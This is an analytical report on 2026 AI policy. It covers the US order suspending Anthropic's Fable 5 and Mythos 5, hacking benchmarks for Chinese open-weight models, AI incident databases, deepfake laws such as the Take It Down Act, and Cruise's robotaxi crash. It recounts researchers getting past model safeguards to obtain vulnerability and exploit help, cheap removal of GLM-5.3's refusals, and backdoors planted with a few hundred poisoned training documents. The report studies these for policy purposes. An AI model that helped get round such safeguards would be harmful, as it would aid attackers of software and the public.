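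On 12 June Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required an export licence before any foreign person could use either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic could not check its users' nationality at short notice, so it cut off access for everyone.

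Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by researchers at Amazon, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House before the letter went out. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, would neither confirm nor deny this when a member of Congress asked him in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. Other departments had not reviewed the order, and Kessler said they did not need to.

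The government published neither the order nor its reasons at the time, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) pointed out. Most of the public evidence therefore comes from Anthropic, which had a strong interest in playing down the danger. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) described the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. The company later reported that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of an exploit.

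What matters for risk is how much a jailbroken model adds to the help that attackers can already get elsewhere:

added risk = number of attacks attempted × (chance of success with the model − chance of success without it) × severity

If Anthropic's tests are right, the difference in brackets was close to zero for Amazon's technique. In that case, officials could have learned little about the hazard from Amazon's report, though it was salient. They may still have read it as a warning that someone who got past the classifiers once might do so again, for a task at which Fable 5 was better than other models. But Anthropic points out that its own staff and outside testers, including the US and UK governments, had attacked the safeguards for thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful tasks. One narrow failure after that much testing is weak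 evidence that a worse one will follow.

The jailbreak also doesn't explain why the order covered Mythos 5. A way around Fable 5's safeguards was no reason to withdraw a model that had fewer safeguards by design and was available only to trusted partners. Kessler said officials were worried about who could reach the underlying model, and that concern would give them a reason to restrict both. The way access returned also fits his account. On 26 June Commerce let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, but it kept the controls on Fable 5 until 30 June. Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day with a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also stopped more harmless coding requests.

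Some observers suspected a political motive, because the Department of War had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in February. This became harder to believe on 25 June, when Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that the White House wanted OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had approved. The government still treated the companies somewhat differently, making a request to OpenAI before its launch but giving Anthropic an order three days after its launch. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the government's framework for reviewing new models is voluntary in name only. Kessler came close to agreeing when he told Congress that companies now knew his bureau could limit models whose developers did not cooperate.

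### How the models compare at hacking

Z.ai released GLM-5.2's weights on 16 June, four days after the order to Anthropic. CAISI measured the model's hacking skill with ExploitBench, a public benchmark built on 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the engine that runs websites' code in the Chrome browser. For each vulnerability, the model gets a flawed copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and tries to build the most powerful exploit it can. It can earn up to 16 marks per vulnerability, for steps ranging from reproducing a crash to running any code the attacker chooses. The score is the percentage of available marks earned.

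Two stronger Chinese models followed. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July, and the British and American institutes tested it together (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August, along with a score for it (ChinaTechNews, *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3*, 2026).

| Model | Developer | Access | ExploitBench score | Source of the score |
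|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | Open weights | 21.4% | CAISI |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | Hosted at first, weights planned for late July | 32% | UK AISI and CAISI |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | Hosted, open to the public | 38.1% | CAISI |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | Hosted, open to the public | 40.7% | CAISI |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | Open weights | 54.4% | Z.ai |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | Hosted, for selected organisations | 57.2% | CAISI |

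The joint British and American test gave GLM-5.2 a score of 24%, compared with 21.4% in the table, so small gaps in the table mean little. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April, is the closest comparison in the table for the models withdrawn in June. GLM-5.2 scored well under half as much as Mythos Preview, so in June the government was stricter with the more capable model. But CAISI tested the American models with their added safeguards switched off. Fable 5's customers had to get past those safeguards, so the scores exaggerate how much hacking help an ordinary Fable 5 user could get.

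They also give credit for exploits that stop short of a break-in. Kimi K3 never ran code of its choice on any of the 41 vulnerabilities, while the most capable models did so on 20 on average. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average, Kimi K3 step 17, and the best American models between steps 28 and 29. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, although the network had no defenders.

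### Hosted models and published weights

Anthropic had kept Fable 5's weights private, so it could switch the model off on the day the letter arrived and later give every user the new classifier at once. Z.ai had no such control over GLM-5.2 once people had copied the weights, and even an order from the Chinese government could only have stopped it from releasing the next version.

The law made the same distinction between the two companies. Commerce could give Anthropic orders because it is an American company, but even then Commerce had to stretch its powers. It treated using a model over the internet as an export, although it had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not one. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to cancel the order. Z.ai was already on the Entity List, the US trade blacklist, but had still published its models.

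Z.ai considered GLM-5.3 so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it held the weights back for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It then released them under a licence that lets anyone use and change the model (*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*). On 17 September CAISI called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, and that the same attacks failed against Claude models with safeguards.

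Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but Japan's AI Safety Institute also found an increase in skill. It tested GLM-5.3 in October and found it more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to the news site 日本時事新聞 (2026). The skill also has defensive uses. Z.ai and its partners used GLM-5.3 to find 2,436 verified vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, and the projects' owners can fix the flaws they learn about.

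By September, anyone could download a model about as good at writing exploits as the one Anthropic had kept from the public in April. The US government responded by publishing assessments, a much weaker measure than a recall. Neither hazard nor Chinese origin explains the weaker response. Jurisdiction and technology explain it better, because Commerce issued an order where it had the legal authority and technical means to enforce one.

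Restricting American models can still give defenders time to repair software, though the delay does much less good if nobody uses it for that. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that recent open-weight models performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. Anthropic used its lead over open models to let defenders search critical software with Mythos Preview, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities.

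### Why American companies chose Chinese models

Some members of Congress did focus on the models' origin. In April 2026 two House committees began investigating American companies that use Chinese open-weight models, and their Republican chairmen, John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, published a report on 20 November. The announcement from the House Select Committee on China, *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), lists the main subjects as the models' origin, data and training, possible copying from other models, and how companies acquire them.

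The committees used three companies as examples. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, built its flagship model Composer 2 on a model from Moonshot AI. DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost it at least $5,000 in computing and serving.

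Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports the committees' view that companies use the Chinese models because they are cheap, easy to customise and good. In the ranking the committees consulted, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones. Airbnb and DoorDash had paid the Chinese developers nothing. The companies chose these models despite a conspicuous national label, so the salience hypothesis does not describe their decisions well. Their choices agree with the YouGov survey, in which people picked price far more often than a provider's nationality.

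The Chinese origin of the model underneath Cursor's Composer 2 was not salient to customers, because it became public only after an independent developer identified the model. The discovery gave customers a reason to ask new questions, but it did not change how the model behaved.

It is much less clear whether the companies assessed the hazards. DoorDash told the committees that its engineers had downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers, and the committees read companies' internal evaluation records. But the accounts by Bot Mutiny and Smalley do not mention any test for agent hijacking or hidden triggers. The $5,000 threshold measures how much DoorDash uses a model, which says something about the company's exposure but not about how hazardous the model is.

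Airbnb's hosting arrangement reduced one hazard. The committees themselves think user data are much less likely to go straight to China when a company runs the model on American servers, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Airbnb may have chosen this arrangement for security, or simply because it needed control of the weights to customise them. The cybersecurity expert Mark Montgomery told Smalley that companies "ignore security and safety issues" to save money. The evidence shows that they wanted to save money, but it doesn't show that they ignored security.

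A proper assessment of any model, Chinese or American, would start from what the system reads and what it can do. Airbnb's assistant reads messages from strangers, which is where an attacker would hide instructions. If one exchange in 10,000 contained an attack (an invented rate), the assistant would receive eight attacks a day. The harm would depend on whether it can issue refunds or see other guests' bookings, and on how often attacks on the version of Qwen it uses succeed.

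### The case for rules based on origin

The two chairmen made 12 recommendations. The strictest would bar Chinese-developed models from federal systems and federal contract work, with narrow waivers, and from high-risk uses in critical infrastructure. The others include an American open-weight programme, systematic evaluation of Chinese models, and an "AI bill of materials", which is a list of the models inside a product. With such a list, Cursor's customers could have seen which models they were using.

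The strongest argument for a rule based on origin is that tests may miss deliberately hidden behaviour. Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Is Spreading Fast. Here's How to Stop the Security Risks*, cites research in which as few as 250 poisoned training documents planted a backdoor in a model with 13 billion parameters. A backdoor makes the model misbehave only when its input contains a particular trigger, so the model can pass every safety test that doesn't include the trigger. As the earlier calculation showed, a test that cannot detect a hazard gives buyers no reason to change their earlier beliefs about it.

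But this danger is not specific to China, as Fedasiuk himself says. Anyone who can get 250 documents into an American company's training data could attempt the same thing. A stricter rule for Chinese models therefore requires evidence that their developers are more likely to plant a backdoor or be forced to. Fedasiuk gives no example of a Chinese developer doing so, but he cites the Chinese intelligence law that critics of DeepSeek's app also cited. Apart from users' data, the law matters most for future versions of a model. A company that keeps running the copy it has already downloaded is safe from later changes, but not from a fault already in that copy.

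The chairmen also rely on evidence about how particular developers have behaved. On 8 September the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI issued a joint advisory on distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the House report, the agencies assessed that six leading Chinese developers had distilled American frontier models on an industrial scale, and that their government was probably aware of it. The chairmen add that major developers used fraudulent accounts and proxy networks to collect the answers. If so, buyers have a reason other than nationality to distrust those developers, although copying a competitor's skills is very different from sabotaging one's own customers.

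Chinese military procurement records are weaker evidence. The committees found a July tender that required DeepSeek's model for a military cyber training facility. This shows that the Chinese military finds the model useful, as American companies find Qwen useful, but not that the military influences how DeepSeek trains it.

Dependence on Chinese models is a separate concern that would remain even if every model were harmless. In the foreword to their report, published by the House Homeland Security Committee, the chairmen warn that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its best models. They draw a comparison with Huawei and ZTE, whose network equipment a House committee called a threat in 2012. Phone companies, mostly small and rural ones, kept buying the equipment because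 it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairmen also cite DJI, whose drones had spread to police forces, farms and power companies by the time the government restricted new foreign-made drones in December 2025.

These precedents are a good argument for deciding early, while changing suppliers is still cheap. But the chairmen picked these two memorable cases because the delay proved costly, so they don't give a base rate, which would also require counting the Chinese products that caused no such trouble. In the Huawei case, the chairmen cite the cost of removing the equipment and describe no spying or sabotage carried out with it.

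Software also differs from radio equipment in ways that support both sides. DoorDash estimated that it could take up to six months to replace one Chinese model embedded in a larger system, but that it could switch models for most other uses almost immediately. Finding the models may be harder than replacing them, because people can adapt and rename a model before building it into another product. The chairmen's proposed bill of materials addresses this problem, and companies could apply it to models from every country.

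Their argument about dependence also applies to American models. Fable 5's customers lost access without warning on 12 June, while companies running their own copies of Qwen could keep using them. Nobody can recall published weights, which worries governments but protects businesses from a sudden loss of access. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told Axios for *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) that Chinese models would be an attractive back-up for some uses, with relatively little risk when they are open.

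### The case for testing models and controlling their use

Judging models by origin would put GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 in the same category, although GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced only two months after GLM-5.2, scored more than twice as high on ExploitBench. Officials also could not have known from origin alone that Fable 5 deserved more attention in June than GLM-5.2. They needed measurements of the models' skill and safeguards, and those measurements can become out of date within months.

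Fedasiuk accepts most of the concerns about Chinese models but opposes a general ban. People can download DeepSeek's models and Qwen from dozens of sites, and a ban broad enough to work would catch thousands of adapted versions whose makers have no connection to Chinese intelligence. He would have the Commerce Department set minimum scores on standard safety tests for any model that American cloud companies distribute. He expects many Chinese models to fail, but a secure one could pass, and American models would have to meet the same minimums. He would also bar federal contractors from using models that process data in places a hostile government can reach, which addresses the data hazard while still allowing self-hosted copies.

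Controls on use also have to match the hazard. Keeping Chinese models out of federal offices protects those offices from faults in the models, but not from a criminal who uses GLM-5.3 to attack them. In the chairmen's own example, someone broke into several large South Korean banks and other financial firms in late September and early October, reportedly using a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. The banks would have been just as vulnerable if they had used only American AI. Faster repairs and shared threat warnings, which the chairmen also recommend, would do more against such attacks than a purchasing ban.

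Safeguards on open models offer little protection against determined criminals. According to Bot Mutiny, the House report estimates that reducing GLM-5.3's refusal rate from about 95% to between 3% and 6% costs $4,400. Minimum test scores for cloud companies would make misuse less convenient, but an attacker with a few thousand dollars and a private copy could avoid them. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* therefore argues that regulators should consider how a developer releases a model and how many people it reaches, as well as its dangerous capabilities, and should check again after significant retraining.

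Testing can also come too late. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2 three weeks after anyone could download the weights. But CAISI and its British counterpart published their results for Kimi K3 on 23 July, four days before Moonshot AI's deadline for releasing the weights. They reported that the model's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting to develop exploits. Neither body could make Moonshot AI delay the release, so a test before release can prevent harm only if the developer or the Chinese government is willing to act on the result.

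## Which recorded AI incidents drew a response

The American orders and proposals on hacking models dealt with harm that might happen. Incident databases cover harm that people say has already happened, so readers can use them to compare the damage with the response. But their compilers learn about most incidents from the news, so what the databases include depends on media attention as well as on harm.

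### How news stories become incident records

Sean McGregor modeled the AI Incident Database on aviation safety databases. Specialists investigate plane crashes and publish what went wrong, so the whole industry can learn from each one. Most AI failures get no such investigation, and the database relies instead on articles that anyone can submit through a web form. Editors review the articles, group those about the same event into one incident, and require only a "plausible argument" that harm occurred.

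In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) analysed the database as it stood on 10 March 2025, when it held 962 incidents and 4,743 reports. They warn that it is not a representative sample, because journalists prefer surprising or controversial events, almost all the reports are in English, and a handful of people, mostly editors of the database, submitted hundreds of reports each. The number of reports on an incident is also a poor measure of how much the media covered it. One prolific submitter told the researchers about stopping the search for articles when new ones added nothing interesting or when time ran out.

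The OECD's monitor of AI news, which also recorded the DeepSeek bans, is larger and mostly automatic. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that a news service processes over 150,000 articles a day, groups them by event, and passes on the events that involve AI. Language models then sort these into incidents, where AI caused actual harm, hazards, where it plausibly could, and unrelated events. Of about 1,000 AI events a day, between 10 and 30 are classified as incidents or hazards.

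The monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, while coverage is at its peak, and it will probably treat a later article as a separate event. This works much better for a car crash than for a harm that researchers discover over several years. It also separates an incident from any law that follows a year later.

Booth (2026) reported in TIME that the number of incidents in the AI Incident Database rose 50% year over year from 2022 to 2024, and that the first ten months of 2025 had already exceeded the 2024 total. But people also used AI more in those years, and journalists wrote about it more. The OECD therefore divides incidents by all AI events in the news. This rate is stable according to an OECD talk in January 2026, but falling according to the OECD's web page for the monitor. The exposure test requires a rate per use of AI, whereas the OECD's rate would fall if the news carried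 more stories about AI companies' profits, even if no one were safer.

### How coverage differs by topic, country and politics

*Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, an OECD paper from February 2026, sorts the monitor's reports into 14 themes, such as synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks and health. Some themes take up a growing share of the coverage, some a shrinking share, and others come and go. A theme's share can shrink without the harm becoming rarer. For example, privacy's share could shrink if reports on it rose by a tenth while reports on child safety doubled.

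Coverage also depends on where journalists work and whom they write for. For *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected English-language articles published in six countries between January 2022 and October 2024 and used GPT-4o to sort the harms in them into seven categories. Socioeconomic and environmental risks, such as growing inequality, appeared in 44.6% of the South African articles and 25.1% of the Israeli ones. People relying too much on AI or losing control of decisions to it was the least covered category, appearing in 9.3% of all articles in the sample.

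Some of the differences between countries may reflect what AI does in each. That is less likely to explain the differences between left-leaning and right-leaning outlets in the United States, since they cover the same country.

| Risk category | Share of articles, left-leaning US outlets | Share of articles, right-leaning US outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse by malicious people | 36.2% | 43.1% |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 24.9% | 36.1% |
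| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 36.7% | 25.7% |
| Misinformation | 21.6% | 20.8% |

Right-leaning and left-leaning outlets often focused on different victims when they covered the same category. In the discrimination category, right-leaning outlets complained that Google's Gemini had portrayed America's founding fathers as people of colour. Left-leaning outlets reported on a woman, eight months pregnant, whom police arrested after facial recognition software flagged her as a carjacking suspect. This fits Kahan's view that people judge dangers partly by their values. The sample is uneven, though, because the researchers could download only 17.5% of the articles they had selected, and only about 460 of the 7,893 American ones came from right-leaning outlets.

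### What counts as a response

In 2023 the editors of the AI Incident Database began to tag reports that contained a response. They meant an official public statement from a company or person allegedly responsible for the AI system. Richards and colleagues found 163 tagged reports, covering 48 incidents, or 5% of the total. When they read these reports, they found that only five met the editors' definition. (In one place they give the number of reports as 64, but their percentages agree with 163.)

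The five responses included a Microsoft blog post about Tay, a chatbot that posted racist messages within a day of launch, and a company's report on a security robot that collided with a 16-month-old boy in a shopping centre. Google also issued a statement after Gemini generated pictures of racially diverse Nazis. The companies promised to improve but did not explain what they had learned.

Most of the other tagged reports quoted a company's reply to a journalist, which often blamed somebody else, or described how victims, campaigners and lawmakers reacted. The editors had meant to record what the responsible companies did, but they mostly recorded demands from other people.

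A broader definition of a response gives a very different result. Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, had a language model read one article for each of 9,705 entries in three incident databases and list every action that followed the incident. They found at least one action in 6,893 entries, or 71%, and sorted the actions into 32 types. To cover what companies and governments do after an incident, they had to add four categories to an existing taxonomy of ways to reduce AI risk: restricting a system, legal or regulatory action, financial measures such as compensation, and avoidance or denial. Depending on the database, between 77% and 81% of the classified entries contained at least one of the added types.

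Under this definition, a company has responded even if it denies everything. Promises also count, because the researchers did not check whether anyone kept them. The model extracted nine actions from a single article about disturbing videos in the YouTube Kids app, including an apology, the removal of more than 50 channels, and YouTube's statement that it acts quickly when it finds such videos.

Popchanovska and colleagues also point out that most repairs happen out of public view. A company can retrain a model without telling anyone, whereas a lawsuit is public. They also used only one article per entry, usually the first in the database's list, so they could miss later responses, such as a law passed the following year. The 5% and the 71% therefore measure different things, and neither is the share of incidents after which somebody fixed the problem.

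### Incidents with no known developer

Richards and colleagues found that incidents drew fewer responses when the responsible company was publicly known, even though journalists and regulators then had someone to question. The following table converts their percentages into approximate numbers of incidents.

| Who developed and deployed the system | Incidents | Incidents with a tagged response | Share with a tagged response |
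|---|---|---|---|
| The same known company or person | 433 | 16 | 4% |
| Neither is known | 90 | 14 | 15% |
| All other cases | 439 | 18 | 4% |

About 80% of the incidents in the second row involved deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video of real people. Someone can post a deepfake under a false name, so the victim often has nobody to sue or complain to. Richards and colleagues think this lack of recourse drove parents, schools and lawmakers to act.

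The finding rests on only 14 incidents, and the tags may exaggerate it. An unknown developer cannot issue an official statement, so every response tagged in the second row must have come from someone else. If the editors had tagged the reactions of victims and lawmakers as thoroughly in the other rows, the gap might be smaller. For example, the database contains 41 Tesla crashes, and a regulator's investigation of any of them would be a response even if no editor tagged it.

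Richards and colleagues also suspect that companies respond more seriously when the victims are powerful. The comparison covers only two incidents, both involving Microsoft. The company responded to Tay, which harmed users, with a blog post, but when a later incident harmed an organisation, it opened an official investigation within a month.

Three incidents had far more tagged responses than the rest: the Gemini affair, an accusation that Sports Illustrated had published articles by AI-generated fake authors, and fake nude images at a New Jersey high school. The first two did not physically injure anyone, so their prominence supports the salience hypothesis. The New Jersey incident did serious harm, and its responses are the best documented in the database.

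### The fake images at Westfield High School

In 2023, boys at Westfield High School used an AI app to make nude images with the faces of real girls, according to the family of Francesca Mani, one of the victims (CBS News' *New Jersey teen victimized by AI porn attends "Take it Down Act"*). The images circulated over the summer, and the school learned of them in October. One student said the images showed more than 30 girls.

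The first tagged response is a letter in which one parent urged the others to demand more from the school. In the second, a group of parents describe their dealings with the school. The parents wanted it to teach students about the misuse of AI, and the principal promised to raise awareness. The police opened an investigation but recovered no images, although some students and staff had reportedly seen them in private group chats. After the local council acknowledged the incident, British newspapers reported it, and American opinion writers called for new laws.

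Mani was told that the only punishment would be a short suspension, because no law covered what had happened (Audacy's *NJ makes it a crime—punishable by 5 years in prison*). The US Justice Department said existing child pornography laws applied to such AI-generated images, but it could not name any prosecution for them under those laws. Mani and her mother, Dorota, began lobbying lawmakers. In March 2024 Dorota Mani testified before the House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity, Information Technology, and Government Innovation (2024).

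New Jersey's governor, Phil Murphy, signed a deepfake law on 2 April 2025, about a year and a half after the school learned of the images. The law allows victims to sue and provides for up to five years in prison. Its connection to Westfield is unusually well documented, since the Governor's Office credits Mani's advocacy with partly inspiring it (*Governor Murphy Signs Bipartisan Legislation Establishing Civil and Criminal Penalties*, 2025).

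The Westfield incident only partly explains New Jersey's law. By the time it passed, at least 20 states had laws on deepfakes in elections, and governors in more than a dozen had signed laws against AI-generated child sexual abuse images (Fortune (2025)). New Jersey's law is also much broader than the incident. It covers deceptive audio and video that people make or share to further other crimes, and the lieutenant governor, who oversees the state's elections, welcomed it as a protection against election interference. New Jersey might well have passed some law on deepfakes without Westfield, though perhaps later or with less attention to sexual images.

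### Whether Westfield led to the Take It Down Act

After the Westfield story broke, two members of Congress reintroduced the Preventing Deepfakes of Intimate Images Act. This fits Birkland's account of how publicity helps people who already have a draft ready. But Congress eventually passed a different bill, the Take It Down Act, which had closer ties to a school in Texas.

In October 2023, a 15-year-old boy at Aledo High School used an app to make fake nude images of Elliston Berry, who was 14, and eight of her friends, according to Fox 4's *Sen. Ted Cruz proposes new legislation*. The images spread on Snapchat. Berry's mother wrote to the company and got no answer, and sheriffs told her not to expect one even though they had a warrant. Eight months later, Senator Ted Cruz of Texas called, and the images came down within an hour.

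Cruz and Senator Amy Klobuchar introduced the Take It Down Act on 18 June 2024. The Hill's *Bipartisan group of senators targets deepfake revenge porn with new legislation* opens with Berry's story. Cruz's press release mentioned only unnamed "high-profile cases" of girls targeted by classmates, but the sponsors' one-page summary, the Senate Commerce Committee's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act*, linked to a Wall Street Journal article about the New Jersey school. The sponsors therefore had both cases in mind.

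Cruz introduced the Take It Down Act on 18 June 2024, eight days before the Senate hearing in Dallas at which the students' families called for federal action. The hearing may have helped the bill advance, but it can't have prompted it, so *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* (Miers, 2025) is wrong to describe the Act as Congress's response to the hearing.

The Senate passed the bill unanimously in two successive Congresses, the House approved it by 409 votes to 2, and President Trump signed it on 19 May 2025. He mentioned Berry and Mani in his remarks (Daily Compilation of Presidential Documents (2025)), and Cruz thanked them, as well as Breeze Liu and Brandon Guffey (The White House's *ICYMI* (2025)). Praise at a signing ceremony is weak evidence of what caused a law, since politicians like to appear beside sympathetic victims. The House Energy and Commerce Committee named no incident when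 it explained why the law was needed.

The contents of the Act are better evidence. Anyone who knowingly publishes a real or AI-generated intimate image of a person without consent now faces up to two years in federal prison, or three if the victim is a minor. Websites had a year to set up a process for removing such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The removal requirement addresses what went wrong for Berry. It would have done less in Westfield, where students reportedly shared the images in private chats and Mani objected to the lack of punishment. Westfield helped make the problem prominent, but Berry's case probably had more influence on what the Act requires.

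In the House debate, recorded in the Congressional Record's *Tools to Address Known Exploitation by Immobilizing Technological Deepfakes* (2025), Representative Bilirakis gave a third example, a Florida teacher who had used yearbook photos to create explicit AI images of students. Bilirakis said the Act would have fully criminalised the teacher's actions. But its new offences cover only publishing an image or threatening to publish it, not making or keeping one, so the Act would not have applied unless the teacher had also published the images or threatened to.

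### A hospital model and a gunshot detector

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to an infection, and hospitals use software to spot it early. Hospital researchers found that a sepsis model from Epic Systems made significantly more errors in practice than the company had advertised. The company's response in the database is a spokesperson's statement that customers could have tailored the model to their own practice. Richards and colleagues mention no recall or new law.

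When a sepsis model misses a case, it is hard to notice that AI was involved. The patient was already ill, and the family can't know that a better model would have raised the alarm. The errors become visible only when someone compares the model's predictions with the outcomes of many patients. This makes the model similar to the "quiet killers" whose toll people underestimated in the study by Lichtenstein and colleagues. But the comparison doesn't prove that lawmakers acted on the smaller problem, because the database has no count of victims for either the sepsis model or the fake images.

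Seven incidents in the database involve police use of ShotSpotter, which locates gunfire from sound recordings. In one, Chicago prosecutors used its recordings as evidence against a man accused of murder. He spent nearly a year in custody before they dropped the case for lack of evidence. Richards and colleagues found hardly any tagged responses to incidents in which a government used AI on the public. The main one was in Detroit, where police changed how they use facial recognition after three false arrests and a successful lawsuit.

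The Chicago case is harder to explain with the salience hypothesis than the sepsis model is. It is a vivid story with an identifiable victim, an innocent man in jail, yet it has no tagged response. It may have received less coverage than the school cases, but we can't tell from the number of reports in the database. The missing tag is also weak evidence that nothing happened, since a city could restrict or drop ShotSpotter without any editor recording it.

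### Other reasons why deepfakes got a law

Berry's dealings with Snapchat are the clearest sign that attention can matter more than harm. The images were just as harmful in the first month as in the eighth, but Snapchat removed them only after Senator Cruz called. Cruz said Snapchat would have acted for Taylor Swift. However, his call may have worked more because of his power than because it drew attention to the images.

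The timing test gives a mixed result for Congress. Publicity surged after October 2023, but the hazard was not new. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *House Report 119-82* (2025) cites a February 2021 magazine article headlined "Deepfake Porn is Ruining Women's Lives" to explain the problem, and in 2022 Congress had given victims of nonconsensual intimate images a right to sue. But AI tools had improved since then, and a schoolchild could now make such images with an app, so the hazard had grown along with the publicity.

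The harm is also severe enough by itself to justify a law. The House committee lists humiliation, depression, self-harm and suicide among its effects. There is less evidence about how common it is. The sponsors stated that up to 95% of deepfake videos online are intimate images published without the subject's consent, but that figure doesn't measure how many people are victims. To estimate the risk, Congress needed a base rate, such as the share of schoolgirls who become victims each year, and the sponsors' summary does not give one.

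A lack of remedies explains the Act at least as well as salience does. Nearly every state had a law against publishing intimate images without consent, and 20 states explicitly covered deepfakes, but penalties varied and enforcement was uneven. A victim could sue only if she knew who had published the images and could afford a lawyer. Few states required websites to do anything (Willkie 2025). Someone who had never heard of Berry or Mani could have read these laws and recommended requiring websites to remove images quickly. The man in Chicago at least had a court that could examine the evidence against him, which may be one reason his case produced less demand for a new law.

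Political opposition is another possible explanation. Anonymous people who post fake nudes have no lobby, and over three dozen organisations backed the Act, including IBM, the technology industry group TechNet and several police associations (Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Leads Colleagues in Unveiling Landmark Bill to Protect Victims*). Rules on gunshot detectors would burden police departments, and rules on sepsis models would burden hospitals and their suppliers. Lawmakers might reasonably expect more opposition to either, however large the harm.

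The New Jersey and Texas cases are best read as vivid incidents that drew attention to a real hazard the law had handled poorly. The incidents probably determined when Congress acted and which victims it had in mind. The severity of the harm and the lack of remedies explain why so few members objected.

Two House Republicans, Thomas Massie and Eric Burlison, objected that the Act could lead to censorship, and some advocacy groups worried that 48 hours is too short to assess a request properly (The Texas Tribune (2025)). Miers, who accepts that the images do serious harm, calls the Act "a weapon of mass censorship". The Act's text gives this concern some support. Websites have good reason to delete an image when in doubt, because they risk enforcement by the Federal Trade Commission if they ignore a valid request but are protected from liability if they remove a lawful image in good faith.

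## Driverless cars, where harm can be counted per mile

The risk from driverless cars is easier to estimate than the risk from deepfakes. Researchers can divide a fleet's crashes by the miles it drives and compare the result with the rate for human drivers on the same streets, which makes the exposure test possible.

Researchers still lack the mileage data to calculate how often most companies' driverless cars crash. California has required companies testing self-driving cars to report crashes since 2014, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of car safety, has done so since 2021, but neither requires them to report how far the cars drove. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily. Its competitors do not, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026)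 from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund. For those companies, researchers can still compare the types of crash, as *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) does.

Raw crash counts are misleading too. Until a rule change in 2025, operators had to report a crash if a robotaxi scraped its underside while turning into a car park, whereas human drivers leave about half of their crashes unreported. IIHS researchers read the reports on 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged that only 22% were serious enough for a reasonable person to tell the police.

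### Cruise's crash and what the company told regulators

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, who landed beneath a robotaxi from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi then rolled 20 feet to the kerb with her pinned underneath (Zipper, 2026, *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*). She survived and received a settlement of roughly $10 million.

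When Cruise briefed officials the next day, its staff described the collision but did not mention that the car had dragged her. Cruise later said it had played them the full video, but California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said the footage it saw ended when the car first stopped. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. In November Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars to change how the software behaves after a collision.

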